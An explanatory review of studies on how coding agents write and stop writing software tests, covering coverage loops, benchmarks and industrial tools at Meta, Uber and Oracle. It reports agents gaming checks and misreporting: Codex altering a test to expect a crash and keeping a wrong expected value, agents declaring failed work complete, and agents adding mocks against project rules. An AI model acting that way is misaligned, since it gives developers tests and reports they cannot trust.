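In one run on geometer, a Python geometry library, Codex wrote 93 tests and ran them four times. Sixteen tests failed on the first run, three on the second, one on the third and none on the fourth, and Codex then stopped. Each failure gave Codex a mismatch between a test and the program to fix. The last run showed that the program's results matched the assertions in all 93 tests, but it gave no information about code that the tests didn't reach.

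A passing test may also check very little. When Pasternak and colleagues replaced the functions in each program with stubs that do nothing useful, 8.1% of Codex's tests, 13.5% of Claude Code's and 10.7% of the developers' still passed.

A test can also pass when its expected value is wrong. In 75 runs (11.1%), Codex kept a wrongly formed oracle. In another run, on geometer, Codex identified that the program calculates the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². For a circle of radius 2, the correct area is 4π, but the finished test requires 8π. All 104 tests in that suite passed.

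In a run on pyflwdir, a library for river networks, Codex wrote a test that expected a clear error message when required inputs were missing. The program instead crashed later, when subtracting one missing value from another, and Codex changed the test to expect the crash.

The instructions partly explain these results. They told the agent to stop when it had finished writing its tests and the whole suite passed, and they didn't mention coverage. They also prohibited changes to the program, so a test that required the correct area would have kept failing, and Codex would have had to leave it out to finish.

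The researchers tried a more detailed prompt on 41 projects. They told Codex to list all the source files first, to take expected values from a specification or an independent calculation, and to measure coverage once the tests passed. Line coverage rose from 92.2% to 96.4% and the mutation score from 70.0% to 73.6%. Since the prompt changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from measuring coverage.

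### A supervisor that decides whether to continue

An agent may stop testing early even when it is asked to raise coverage. In *SCATE*, Sijia Gu, Noor Nashid and Ali Mesbah told Gemini CLI to raise the branch coverage of a Java class as far as possible, and where to find the coverage report. On 80 complicated classes, it stopped at an average of 50.5% line coverage and 43.8% branch coverage. In one run, the agent stopped at 31% branch coverage, gave that figure only when the user asked, and then said that the class needed more testing.

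The researchers call this lazy generation. Agents write tests for simple methods, avoid complicated logic and finish too soon, even with instructions to maximise coverage. A developer can tell the agent to continue, but then has to judge after every round whether another is worthwhile. SCATE is a program that makes this decision. It has three options:

- **Default** starts the agent again with the standard prompt.
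- **Analysis** adds a tool that lists up to ten poorly covered methods. For each, it gives the path through the code with the most uncovered statements, along with the external methods that the code calls.
- **Stop** ends the work on that class.

SCATE chooses between them with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trying options and uses information about the current situation to make each choice. SCATE uses the class's size, complexity, connections to other code, current line and branch coverage, and amount of logic still uncovered.

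After a round that raises coverage, SCATE calculates a reward:

r = g · (1 + ln(1 + c)) − cost

Here g is the share of previously uncovered code that the round covered, averaged over lines and branches, c is the number of newly covered methods and decision points, and the cost is in dollars. A round that adds no coverage gets −0.5 minus its cost, and stopping gets 0.

Suppose a round raises line coverage from 60% to 70% and branch coverage from 50% to 60%. It covers a quarter of the missing lines and a fifth of the missing branches, so g is 0.225. If c is 9 and the round costs $0.10, the reward is 0.225 × 3.30 − 0.10, or about 0.64. A round that costs the same and achieves nothing gets −0.60. If these were the only possible outcomes, another round would be worth running when its chance of success was above about 48%.

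SCATE has to estimate the reward before the round. For Default and Analysis, it calculates

score = xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The vector x describes the class, and θ contains weights learned from the option's past rewards, so the first term is the predicted reward. The matrix A records the situations in which SCATE has already tried the option. The second term uses this record to add a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks with experience, and α sets the bonus's size. Stop always scores 0, so SCATE stops when both other scores are negative. Unlike CovQValue, SCATE looks only one round ahead.

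SCATE keeps the new tests only if they compile, pass, and do not reduce coverage. This protects the suite from broken tests, but it also discards correct tests that fail because the program has a bug.

Gu and colleagues trained the supervisor on 40 classes and evaluated it on the 80 others. These are the averages per class with Gemini CLI, running the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

| Setup | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Cost |
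|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, standard prompt | 50.5% | 43.8% | – | $0.08 |
| Eight rounds, standard prompt | 77.3% | 70.2% | 59.6% | $0.80 |
| Eight rounds, always with analysis | 74.7% | 67.5% | 58.1% | $0.57 |
| SCATE, 7.9 rounds on average | 82.8% | 74.7% | 64.7% | $0.69 |

The paper's main result is a gain of 32.3 points in line coverage over a single round. But repeating the standard prompt eight times gains 26.8 points, so the bandit adds only the other 5.5. Training it took 13 hours and cost $48.40. Like the loops that always measure coverage, SCATE gained most at the start, and by the tenth round it added less than one point.

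Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 needed far less supervision. In one round, it covered 84.3% of the lines for $0.52, slightly more lines than Gemini CLI covered with SCATE's help, and at a lower price. SCATE raised Claude Code's coverage to 90.3% in an average of 2.1 rounds, for a total of $1.14 per class.

### When fewer tests are better

A short test suite can also be good. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, gave agents 90 tasks that each ask for tests of a particular behavior in a large open-source project. One task concerns k6, a tool that simulates many users to test how a website handles heavy traffic. The task describes four scenarios, including one in which a simulated user becomes slow and the others take over its work.

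The agent submits its tests with a list of their names. To succeed, it has to pass three checks:

1. A language model confirms that the list is accurate.
2. The tests pass on the original program, then fail after the evaluators replace the relevant code with a stub.
3. A language model finds every required case on a checklist written by software engineers.

In the May 2026 paper, GPT-5.4 in Codex had the best result, at 44%. Claude Fable 5.1 now leads the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* page, at 67%.

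Raghavendra and colleagues found that stronger models wrote fewer tests and aimed them more precisely at the requested behavior. The scoring favors small, precise suites because every listed test has to fail on the stub, so one irrelevant test can fail the whole task. If each test independently had a 2% chance of passing on the stub, a suite of 10 would meet this requirement 82% of the time, but a suite of 40 only 45%. The Code Metal study had no such penalty, and its agents had to test whole projects rather than a few scenarios, so Claude Code's hundreds of tests were an advantage.

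Precision also depends on which scenario the agent tests. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming mail in the document manager paperless-ngx. Its test used messages that the program had already seen, so it expected a result of 0 and an unchanged mailbox. The test still passed when the evaluators replaced the function with a stub that did nothing and returned 0. A test with unread messages could have checked that the function marks them as read, and would have failed on the stub.

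Scale Labs reported that missing tests were a more common problem than irrelevant ones. Agents usually tested what the code should do, but rarely what it should not do or what it should leave unchanged. An agent can therefore stop testing too early even when it has only a few behaviors to test.

### Model, prompt or surrounding software

Coding agents can also stop too late. *Termination Lag* (2026) examined five models on three benchmarks in which agents write patches. In its main experiments, a median of 35–60% of the steps in a successful run came after the agent had produced a correct patch. Agents seem to be poor judges of when they are done, since they stop too early on some tasks and too late on others.

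In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, in two agent programs on bug-fixing tasks. In runs where the model's own tests passed, the work after they first passed made up 42% of the cost in mini-SWE-agent and 66% in SWE-agent, which adds a review before submission. The surrounding software, or the prompt that comes with it, therefore affects when the same model stops, and so do the model's habits. Prompting the model to stop sooner didn't work, but fine-tuning it on shortened versions of its own runs cut costs by 30%, with an uncertain effect on quality.

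For test writing, it is harder to separate the effects of the model from those of the agent software. Claude Code and Codex received the same prompt in the Code Metal study, but they differ in both. In SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls in their companies' own agent programs as in mini-SWE-agent, but neither model scored clearly better at writing tests in its company's program.

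In the SCATE experiment, restarting the agent with the same model, prompt and agent program raised line coverage from 50.5% to 77.3%. The model was able to write many of the missing tests but had stopped before doing so. A short program that checks coverage and restarts the agent can correct much of the problem, whatever causes the agent to stop early.

However, more time doesn't correct a misunderstanding. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models long programming projects divided into steps, with two to four hours per step. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Only 12% of failed steps came close to the time limit, but successful attempts at the same step took about as long as failed ones.

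The difference was mainly in what the agents checked their work against. In one project, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for laying out web pages that passed all the public tests but gave some elements the wrong size. Only 2 of the public tests covered elements of that type, compared with 22 of the held-out tests. In a project on encrypted connections, a successful agent found an independent set of conformance tests, ran it and fixed the bugs it exposed.

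## Coverage loops in use at Uber and for GraalVM's Java libraries

Companies also run coverage loops on software they maintain and release. A generated test is useful to them only if it gets into the codebase, so it has to build in the company's own system, pass every time, and usually satisfy the engineer who reviews it. Uber has offered a coverage loop to all its engineers since August 2025. Oracle uses one to test about 1,000 Java libraries, where the main task is to get particular lines of code to run. Meta had built a simpler tool two years earlier.

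### Meta's TestGen-LLM

In 2023, Meta began using language models to extend the tests that its engineers had written for the Instagram and Facebook apps. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe the tool, TestGen-LLM. It gives a model an existing test class (a file of related tests), usually along with the code under test, and asks for more tests. Each new test has to get through three filters:

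1. It has to build.
2. It has to pass on five runs in a row, which removes tests that pass only sometimes.
3. It has to cover at least one line that no existing test covers.

An engineer then reviews the remaining tests. The second filter also removes any test that fails because the app has a bug. Alshahwan and colleagues acknowledge this. The tool can't distinguish such a test from one with a wrong expected value, and they consider a wrong value the more likely cause of a failure.

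Meta tried the tool on 86 Instagram components that already had test classes. At least one new test built for 75% of the classes, built and passed reliably for 57%, and also raised coverage for 25%. The paper's abstract presents these figures as shares of the generated tests, but the success rate for individual tests was far lower. When Meta used the tool more widely in late 2023, only about 4% of attempts produced a test that built, passed reliably and raised coverage.

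Meta's engineers reviewed the surviving tests during three events that November and December. The paper gives an acceptance rate of 73%, which seems to leave out suggestions that nobody reviewed. Engineers accepted 196 of all 339 suggestions, or 58%. They rejected two tests for having no assertions. One of these raised coverage by running a function that no test had run before, but it had only a "TODO" comment in place of the assertion.

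Most of the tests added very little coverage. At the first event, 17 tests covered 1,460 new lines, but one test covered 1,326 of them. The median was 2.5 lines per test.

### AutoCover at Uber

Uber's tool, AutoCover, tries to repair failing tests before giving up on them. Rastenis, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Software Test Generation at Industry Scale Using a Multi-Agent Architecture*, describe five agents, each with its own task:

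1. The Preparer measures existing coverage and lists scenarios for each function, including edge cases. It then ranks what to test.
2. The Generator writes new tests or extends existing ones, working on many functions at once.
3. The Executor builds and runs each test separately, which shows how much coverage each one adds.
4. The Validator checks the tests against Uber's list of good testing practices. It also creates a limited number of mutants and, when one survives, asks for better inputs or stricter assertions.
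5. The Fixer repairs tests that failed or that the Validator rejected. It undoes repairs that make a test worse and stops working on a test after repeated failures.

AutoCover counts a test as viable if it passes and either raises code coverage or covers a new scenario. It can therefore keep some useful tests that TestGen-LLM would discard. In the shop example, a test with a total of 50 adds no coverage, but it can cover a new scenario because the total is exactly at the limit.

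However, a language model infers these scenarios from code that may be wrong. If the code computes the wrong fee and the test expects the correct one, the test will fail, and AutoCover will send it to the Fixer for repair. The paper describes no step that reports such a failure as a possible bug.

Engineers can use AutoCover in three ways. In the code editor, it runs in the background and shows finished tests as comments, which the engineer can insert or dismiss. On the command line, engineers can request tests for particular files or functions. In headless mode, AutoCover works through large parts of the codebase on its own and sends the tests to the teams that own the code for review. In August and September 2025, it generated hundreds of thousands of tests a month in the editor, tens of thousands in headless mode and thousands on the command line.

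Most of these tests never reach the codebase. About 20% of the Java tests, 40% of the Go tests and 80% of the Python tests were viable. Engineers accepted about 44% of the viable tests they saw in the editor. If the same rates applied in every mode, 100 generated Go tests would include about 40 viable ones, and engineers would accept about 18 of those.

AutoCover nevertheless accounted for about 11% of the new tests that Uber reviewed and added to its codebase. This share may be out of date because other agents probably now write many tests without AutoCover. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) attributes more than 70% of the company's pull requests (proposed code changes) to agents.

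Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. Uber aims for at least 85% coverage of new code, and Rastenis and colleagues note that coverage targets may have influenced which tests engineers accepted. An engineer just short of the target has a reason to accept a test that does little besides raise coverage.

In a survey about AI-assisted testing, 70% of 23 active AutoCover users rated the quality of its tests as good or excellent, but none of the six people who had largely stopped using the tool did. The most common complaint was that the tests ignored a project's own conventions. Some people also found them too long, with unnecessary assertions.

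In a controlled experiment, the researchers gave AutoCover and general coding agents an hour on each of nine pieces of Uber's Go code. The table shows the median coverage.

| Tool | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCover | 93.2% | 98.5% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Cursor 0.46.8 | 0% | 0% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Cursor 1.7.54 | 0% | 97.0% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Cursor 2.3 | 0% | 0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
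| Claude Code 2.0.75 | 0% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 100% |

The oldest version of Cursor, which was the baseline before Uber released AutoCover, did badly. The later agents reached nearly the same coverage as AutoCover, whose remaining advantage is mostly speed. Two experts preferred AutoCover's tests, but they compared them only with tests from the oldest Cursor. AutoCover's progress slows as coverage rises: it took a median of 8 minutes to reach 90% coverage and 42 minutes to reach 100%.

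The main figure for coverage in everyday use comes from Uber's 2025 conference talk, *From Pilot to Platform*. The speakers said that AutoCover had raised "developer platform coverage by about 10%", but did not specify which code this included or whether they meant percentage points. They said the increase "maps to about 21,000 dev hours saved", so they seem to have calculated the hours from the coverage gain rather than measured how long engineers spent on tests. The saving would be about four hours for each of Uber's 5,000 developers.

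The paper gives no dollar costs, but it describes how Uber limits spending. In the editor, AutoCover waits until five minutes after an engineer last saved a file, to avoid writing tests for code that is still changing. It also arranges its prompts so that the model provider can cache and reuse the parts that stay the same. About 54% of the Generator's tokens came from this cache, as did 92% of the Validator's tokens in the editor.

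### A thousand Java libraries for GraalVM

GraalVM is Oracle's software for compiling and running Java programs. Its Native Image tool turns a Java program into a standalone executable that starts about ten times faster and uses much less memory. The executable includes only the code that the tool can identify as needed.

The tool can miss code that a program looks up by name while running. For example, a library might read the name of a class from a settings file and then load that class, a technique called reflection. Unless a metadata file lists such classes, Native Image may leave them out, and the program can then fail when it tries to load one.

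Developers can create this file by running tests on ordinary Java while a tracing tool records each dynamic access (a use of reflection or a similar feature). The tool records only accesses in code that runs, so GraalVM's *Collect Metadata with the Tracing Agent* advises developers to cover as many paths through the code as possible. Coverage suits this task better than it suits finding bugs, because even a test without assertions adds to the record if it triggers a dynamic access.

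Coverage here means the share of dynamic access call sites (the places where a library makes these lookups) that ran during testing, not the share of lines. The logging library logback has 33 such sites, and the web server Tomcat has 205. Tests could reach all 33 sites in logback, for 100% coverage, and still leave most of the library's other code untested.

ShiftMag's *Teaching AI Agents to Test 1,000 Java Libraries* reports on a talk by Vojin Jovanovic and Mihailo Markovic of Oracle, who explained how they developed the pipeline. They gave an agent progressively more specific information about logback and the database H2:

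| What the agent received | Coverage of logback | Coverage of H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and a request for comprehensive tests | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| A list of every call site as well | 97% | 84.3% |
| After each round, only the sites still uncovered | 100% | 96.1% |

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, produced the list in the second row. The list gave the class, method and line of every call site, and the agent reached the higher figures in five iterations. Plain prompting did so badly partly because the prompt asked for comprehensive tests, while the team scored them on a small set of lines that the model wasn't told about. ShiftMag doesn't report how many iterations plain prompting got, so repetition may explain some of the difference.

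For some larger libraries, a list of uncovered call sites was not enough, so the team added a profiler. It samples the running program and shows where a test came close to a call site but took another path. TestWeaver uses its closest tests in much the same way. The team's coverage rose from 50% to 72% for Guava, a collection of general-purpose Java code, and from 45% to 83% for Tomcat. Some of the remaining sites can't run, such as one that needs a security service available only on Java 6. In the prompt, the team tells the agent to explain why it can't reach a site.

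The project now supports 1,021 libraries and covers 90% of their call sites, compared with 14% when people maintained the tests. The 90% figure excludes five large Hibernate libraries that were in the project before the pipeline. One of them, Hibernate Core, has 264 call sites.

The project cost about $1,700 in tokens, or less than $2 per library. That doesn't include the engineers' time or the use of Jovanovic's home computer, which ran the pipeline around the clock. The team had started with Codex, which cost $35 for logback alone. A much simpler agent got the same results for about a tenth of the price.

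The pipeline also reviews its own changes and either merges them or passes them to a person. It needs rules for this because an agent can raise coverage without testing the library. GraalVM's *Review library-update-request PRs* gives an example from HikariCP, a library that manages database connections. A bad test itself uses reflection to check that a method called `setPassword` exists, which shows only that the test code uses reflection, not that the library does. A better test sets a password through the library's normal interface and reads it back.

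GraalVM's *Review library-new-request PRs* rejects placeholder tests for new libraries and requires more than 20% coverage if there are any call sites to cover. It also warns that high coverage doesn't prove the metadata is complete, because the count can miss entries needed through other libraries.

Tests normally have to pass both on ordinary Java and in the compiled executable. If a test passes on ordinary Java but fails in the executable, the metadata may be missing an entry. Copying expected values from the existing program is harmless here, since the executable is supposed to behave exactly like the original, bugs included. But if no test reaches a call site, the tests can pass in both versions while the metadata still lacks an entry, and the problem may not be noticed until somebody's application fails.

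### Failures in production

ShiftMag doesn't report whether such failures have become rarer, and the AutoCover paper doesn't give the number of production failures or bugs found. Companies can count accepted tests and newly covered lines immediately, but a regression test is useful only when a later change breaks something. Uber could measure this by tracking how often AutoCover's tests fail because of a real bug, or by comparing production failures in similar code with and without its tests.

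*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has used and updated TestGen-LLM for two years. The researchers used the original version to generate tests for existing code, then ran those tests on the next proposed change. About 1% of the tests that raised coverage failed on the change (14 of 1,440). When tests did not have to raise coverage, 2% failed (89 of 4,499).

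Most such failures are false alarms, because engineers usually change a program's behavior on purpose. Still, the result is no evidence that tests that raise coverage are better at detecting changes. Meta had earlier found that about half of the tests that detect simulated bugs add no coverage, so TestGen-LLM's third filter would discard them.

Meta now also generates tests that are meant to fail. For a risky change, a language model infers what the engineer intended and what could go wrong. The tool then looks for tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. Fixed rules and other language models help remove likely false alarms. If a failure still looks suspicious, a team member describes the new behavior to the engineer and asks whether it was intended. The engineer can then judge whether the failure matters, whereas TestGen-LLM discards failing tests without that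 judgment.

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers with reports of possible bugs, eight of which were real. Becker and colleagues concluded that four of the eight would have caused serious failures in production. The other 33 reports were false alarms, but each took engineers only a few minutes to dismiss.

Eight bugs is a small number, and the paper doesn't report how many others the tool missed. Still, they are more direct evidence of improved reliability than Uber or Oracle has provided. The tool chooses tests by what a change might break rather than by how much coverage they add.

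## How well tested are the pull requests that agents submit?

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase that developers can review before anyone merges it. Coding agents now submit many pull requests to open-source projects, usually to add a feature or fix a bug. Testing is only one part of such a task, and the agent may not have a coverage loop like the ones at Uber and Oracle.

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests submitted by agents, 532 with Java code and 4,350 with Python code. They took them from AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests from five agents (Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin).

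Of the 4,387 pull requests that changed the program itself, 2,176 (49.6%) also changed tests. Some of the others probably needed no new tests. For instance, AIDev labels 37.6% of the Java pull requests without test changes as documentation work. But most of the rest fixed bugs or added features.

### Running each project twice

A pull request is usually too small to change a project's overall coverage much. If tests cover 8,000 of 10,000 lines, adding 20 untested lines lowers coverage from 80% to 79.8%. Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with AI Agents*, measured overall coverage in three TypeScript projects before and after agents added tests. In each project, statement coverage changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

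Dipongkor and colleagues therefore measured diff coverage, the share of a pull request's new executable lines that tests run. They separated the contribution of the agent's tests as follows:

1. They reconstructed each change by comparing the code before and after the pull request, and separated the changes to test files from the rest.
2. They ran the project's whole test suite on the finished version and recorded which new lines ran.
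3. They undid the agent's test changes, kept its changes to the program, and ran the suite again.
4. They subtracted the second result from the first.

Suppose an agent adds 20 lines to a program. If the existing tests run 12 of them, diff coverage is 60%. If the existing tests and the agent's tests together run 17, diff coverage rises to 85%, and the agent's tests get credit for the 25 percentage points. A new test that runs only the same 12 lines gets no credit, even if it checks them more carefully.

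This method works only if the researchers can build the project and run its tests. They limited this part of the study to merged pull requests from projects with at least ten agent pull requests. They built and measured 10 of the 14 Java projects and 34 of the 55 Python projects, which left 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests. Of these, 64 Java and 605 Python pull requests included test changes.

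### New code that no test runs

Without the agents' tests, the existing test suites covered 61.5% of the new lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. They covered none of the new lines in 64.8% of the Python pull requests.

The Python results may partly reflect problems with running the tests. Python normally executes a file's import lines and function definitions when it loads the file, so any test that loads the file covers them. But tests missed 58.4% of the new import lines and 54.1% of the new definitions, so in many cases no test loaded the file. The project may have had no tests for it, or the tests may have failed to start because a package or a database was missing. The paper doesn't report how many tests failed to run.

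Tests missed 81.0% of the new lines in error-handling blocks in Python and 86.0% in Java, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. Much of this code runs only when something goes wrong, so a test has to cause a failure to reach it.

### Large gains in a minority of pull requests

When agents did change tests, average diff coverage rose by 15.6 points in Java and 9.6 points in Python. The table shows results for all pull requests that changed both code and tests, and for the two largest groups.

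| Type of change | Coverage by existing tests | With the agent's tests | Pull requests that gained coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, new features | 39.7% | 87.0% | 14 of 17 |
| Java, bug fixes | 74.8% | 79.7% | 8 of 29 |
| Java, all | 70.5% | 86.1% | 23 of 64 (35.9%) |
| Python, new features | 18.3% | 31.3% | 99 of 364 |
| Python, bug fixes | 36.4% | 42.9% | 25 of 141 |
| Python, all | 24.8% | 34.5% | 136 of 605 (22.5%) |

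Most of these pull requests gained nothing from the agents' tests and a minority gained a lot, so the averages don't describe a typical pull request. If the ones without a gain also lost nothing, the others gained about 43 points on average in both languages (15.6 ÷ 0.359 and 9.6 ÷ 0.225).

The averages also depend on what the agents worked on. In Java, the 17 pull requests with new features account for about four fifths of the total gain. With fewer features and more bug fixes, the average would have been much lower, even if the agents had tested each kind of change just as well.

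A pull request without a coverage gain isn't always badly tested. Dipongkor and colleagues report that existing tests already covered every new line in 42.2% of the Java cases. This percentage seems to refer to all 64 pull requests, because 27 out of 64 is 42.2%, while no whole number out of the 41 without a gain gives that percentage. If so, only 37 pull requests had room to improve, and 23 of them (62%) did.

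In the remaining Java cases, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. This sample is too small to show that agents tend to delete tests, and a much larger Java study, described below, found that agents delete tests less often than people do.

The Python results are harder to explain. Existing tests fully covered the code in only 8% of the pull requests. Of the pull requests that didn't increase coverage of the agent's own code, 74.8% contained new tests. The researchers conclude that these tests exercised other code, but leave open why. Coverage also wouldn't have increased if the tests couldn't start in the researchers' setup.

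### Newer agents, and developers in the same projects

The version of AIDev that these researchers used ends in mid-2025, which is old for data on coding agents, and the agents' habits were already changing. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) covers AIDev's more popular projects. In those projects, the share of agents' pull requests that added or modified test files rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. For Codex, it rose from 31% in May to 58% in July.

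The coverage study also didn't compare agents with human developers, so it can't show whether agents test their changes worse than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for Java. It uses 114,134 pull requests merged in 391 projects between January 2025 and April 2026, and compares those with signs of agent involvement to the others in the same project. Those others may include some undetected agent work.

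In a typical project, 55.0% of agents' pull requests changed tests, compared with 45.8% of developers' pull requests of the same size. The difference almost disappeared when pull requests from all projects were pooled (60.1% and 59.4%), because agents were more active in projects where people test less. Agents were more likely than developers to add tests and less likely to modify or delete existing ones, which could leave developers with more of the work of updating old tests.

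Milanese and colleagues could measure coverage in 95 projects. Among pull requests that changed both the program and its tests, the test suite covered 51.3% of the new lines from agents and 48.1% of those from developers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 points in the developers' favor to 9 points in the agents' favor. About half of the new lines in these pull requests therefore seem to go untested, whether agents or developers write them.

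The comparable Java figure in the earlier study was 86.1%, from at most ten projects. The two studies calculate their averages differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that coverage figures depend heavily on which projects the researchers could build. Neither sample represents company codebases, where rules on testing and review may be stricter.

In pull requests that changed only tests, agents' tests covered 44.5% of the classes they ran, while developers' tests covered 55.6%. However, only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups.

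A coverage loop could target the new lines that a pull request leaves untested. *Change And Cover* (Zhou, 2026) describes a tool that writes tests for these lines while the developer is still thinking about the change. The tool gives the model related tests and their setup code, which doubled the coverage it achieved. Human reviewers rated the tests 4.53 out of 5 for being worth adding.

### What the tests check

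In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) studied what agents' tests check by looking for test oracles in 33,596 AIDev pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). They combined an agent's edits to the same test file within a pull request into one patch, which gave them 86,156 patches.

A program then searched the added lines for typical assertions and put each patch into one of eight categories. These are the categories, with examples for the shop's code:

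| What the added lines contain | Rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No assertion | Weak | Call `shipping_fee(40)` and ignore the result |
| Only a check that something exists | Weak | The fee is not empty |
| Only a true-or-false check | Weak | `is_valid(order)` is true |
| Only a check that a mock was called | Weak | The program called the payment service |
| Only a comparison with a saved output | Weak | The receipt matches a stored copy |
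| A comparison with a value | Strong | The fee equals 5 |
| A check of an error, a type or the contents of a list | Strong | A negative total causes an error |
| At least two different kinds of strong check | Strong | Both of the above |

By this measure, 80.2% of the patches had a weak oracle or none. Patches with value comparisons alone made up 11.3%, and those with several kinds of strong check made up 5.7%.

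The 80.2% figure probably overstates the problem, because the program checked only the added lines. If a test file already contained good assertions and the agent changed only its setup code, the program classified the patch as "no assertion". Banik and colleagues therefore also looked at newly created test files, where the patch contains the whole file. Strong oracles appeared in 18% of Codex's new test files and 67% of Claude Code's. Codex submitted 65% of all the pull requests in the sample, so the overall result reflects Codex in mid-2025 more than agents in general.

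Even the results for new files are approximate. A new file in a test folder may contain only helper code, which needs no assertions. The program's category matched the human reviewers' category for 86.7% of 384 sampled patches.

A "strong" oracle can also be wrong. The Codex test with the wrong area for a circle would get this rating.

### Whether weak oracles make rejection more likely

Maintainers merged 72.6% of the pull requests whose tests had only weak oracles, but only 59.7% of those with several kinds of strong check. Other differences between the two groups could explain this gap. The pull requests with stronger tests added 4.2 times as much code, received 2.4 times as much review, and belonged to projects with 3.8 times as many stars, where changes may be harder to get accepted.

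After the researchers adjusted for the agent, the size of the change, the project's popularity, the type of task and the programming language, the relationship reversed. Pull requests with several kinds of strong check had 28% higher odds of being merged. For a pull request with a 73% chance, that would raise it to about 77%. The difference is modest, and it doesn't prove that the assertions persuaded anyone, because an agent or user who takes care over assertions may also write better code.

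Most of these pull requests were accepted despite weak oracles. A reviewer who sees test files and a passing run may assume that somebody has checked the behavior.

### Comparing agents' assertions with people's

Other studies make agents' tests look less unusual. In the Java projects that Milanese and colleagues studied, 6.4% of the test methods that agents added had no check of their own, compared with 10.6% of those that developers added. Some of this difference may arise because developers put more checks in shared helper code, which the researchers didn't count.

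These low figures are compatible with the 80.2%, because Milanese and colleagues examined complete test methods and counted any assertion as a check, even one that only confirms a result exists. Their pull requests are also newer, with 40% of the agents' contributions merged in March and April 2026. Agents removed all the checks from 0.79% of the existing tests they modified, and developers did so in 0.49% of theirs, mostly in a few projects.

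In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) rated about 85% of agents' Python assertions and 88% of people's as strong. But their program couldn't read the plain `assert` statements that many Python tests use, and it recognised assertions in only 16% of the agents' files and 7% of the human ones. The researchers acknowledge that this rules out a direct comparison.

None of these studies measured whether the assertions would expose a bug.

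### How a mock can hide a fault

Replacing a database or an outside service with a mock makes tests faster and more predictable, but the mock behaves only as the test's author expects the real component to behave.

Suppose the shop's prices are in dollars, while its payment service expects amounts in cents. An agent writes this checkout code and a test for it:

```
def checkout(total, payments):
    amount = total + shipping_fee(total)
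    receipt = payments.charge(amount)
    return receipt["status"]

def test_checkout():
    payments = Mock()
    payments.charge.return_value = {"status": "paid"}
    assert checkout(40, payments) == "paid"
    payments.charge.assert_called_once_with(45)
```

The total is $40 and shipping costs $5, so the program sends the payment service a charge of 45. The real service would charge 45 cents instead of $45. The mock accepts any amount and always returns "paid", so the test passes.

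Coverage of `checkout` is 100%, including the line that calls the payment service. The test checks the amount, but its expected value contains the same mistake as the program. The test would still count as having a strong oracle, because it compares the returned status with a specific value. A test that used the payment company's trial system could reveal the fault by showing a charge of $0.45.

A mock can also become outdated. If the payment service later returns "succeeded" instead of "paid", the mock will still return "paid". Code that depends on the old answer may fail for customers while its tests pass.

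### How often agents use mocks

In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python projects. They identified agents' commits by author or co-author name. To find mocks, they searched the test code for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". In a manual check of 100 commits, this method was right 94 times.

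Agents added mocks in 36% of the commits in which they changed tests, compared with 26% for other authors. Part of this difference could come from agents working on different projects, so the researchers also compared rates within projects. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median rates were 36% for agents and 28% for others. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, they were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference.

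The study counts mocks without assessing whether each was necessary, so despite its title, it doesn't show that agents use too many. A mock is sometimes the best choice. For example, it can simulate a network failure on demand, which would help agents test the error-handling code they often leave uncovered.

The newer Java study detected no difference in how often agents and developers create mocks, so the higher rate may be specific to certain languages or to the agents of 2025. But the study's estimate is imprecise and leaves out mocks that several tests share.

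Agents read instruction files before starting work, and developers can use these files to specify when to use mocks. In October 2025, Hora and Robbes found about 112,000 such files for Claude Code on GitHub. About 102,000 mentioned tests, but only 13,000 mentioned mocks.

Agents don't always follow such instructions. The project browser-use, which lets agents operate a web browser, tells Claude Code never to mock anything except the language model. The researchers found five commits there in which agents added mocks, and two of them seemed to break this rule.

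## Six thousand faults in AI-written code, and how few the tests caught

Even a strong assertion can contain the wrong expected value. To measure how often tests expose real mistakes, researchers need faulty programs and a correct version of each. Hamidi and colleagues collected 6,066 faulty programs written by language models and had language models write tests for them. Many of the tests used an input that made the program give a wrong answer, but very few reported the answer as wrong.

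### From 233,300 programs to 6,066

The tasks came from four Python benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP contain short exercises, BigCodeBench has tasks that use external libraries, and NaturalCodeBench covers areas such as data science and system administration. Each task has a written description, a reference solution and tests.

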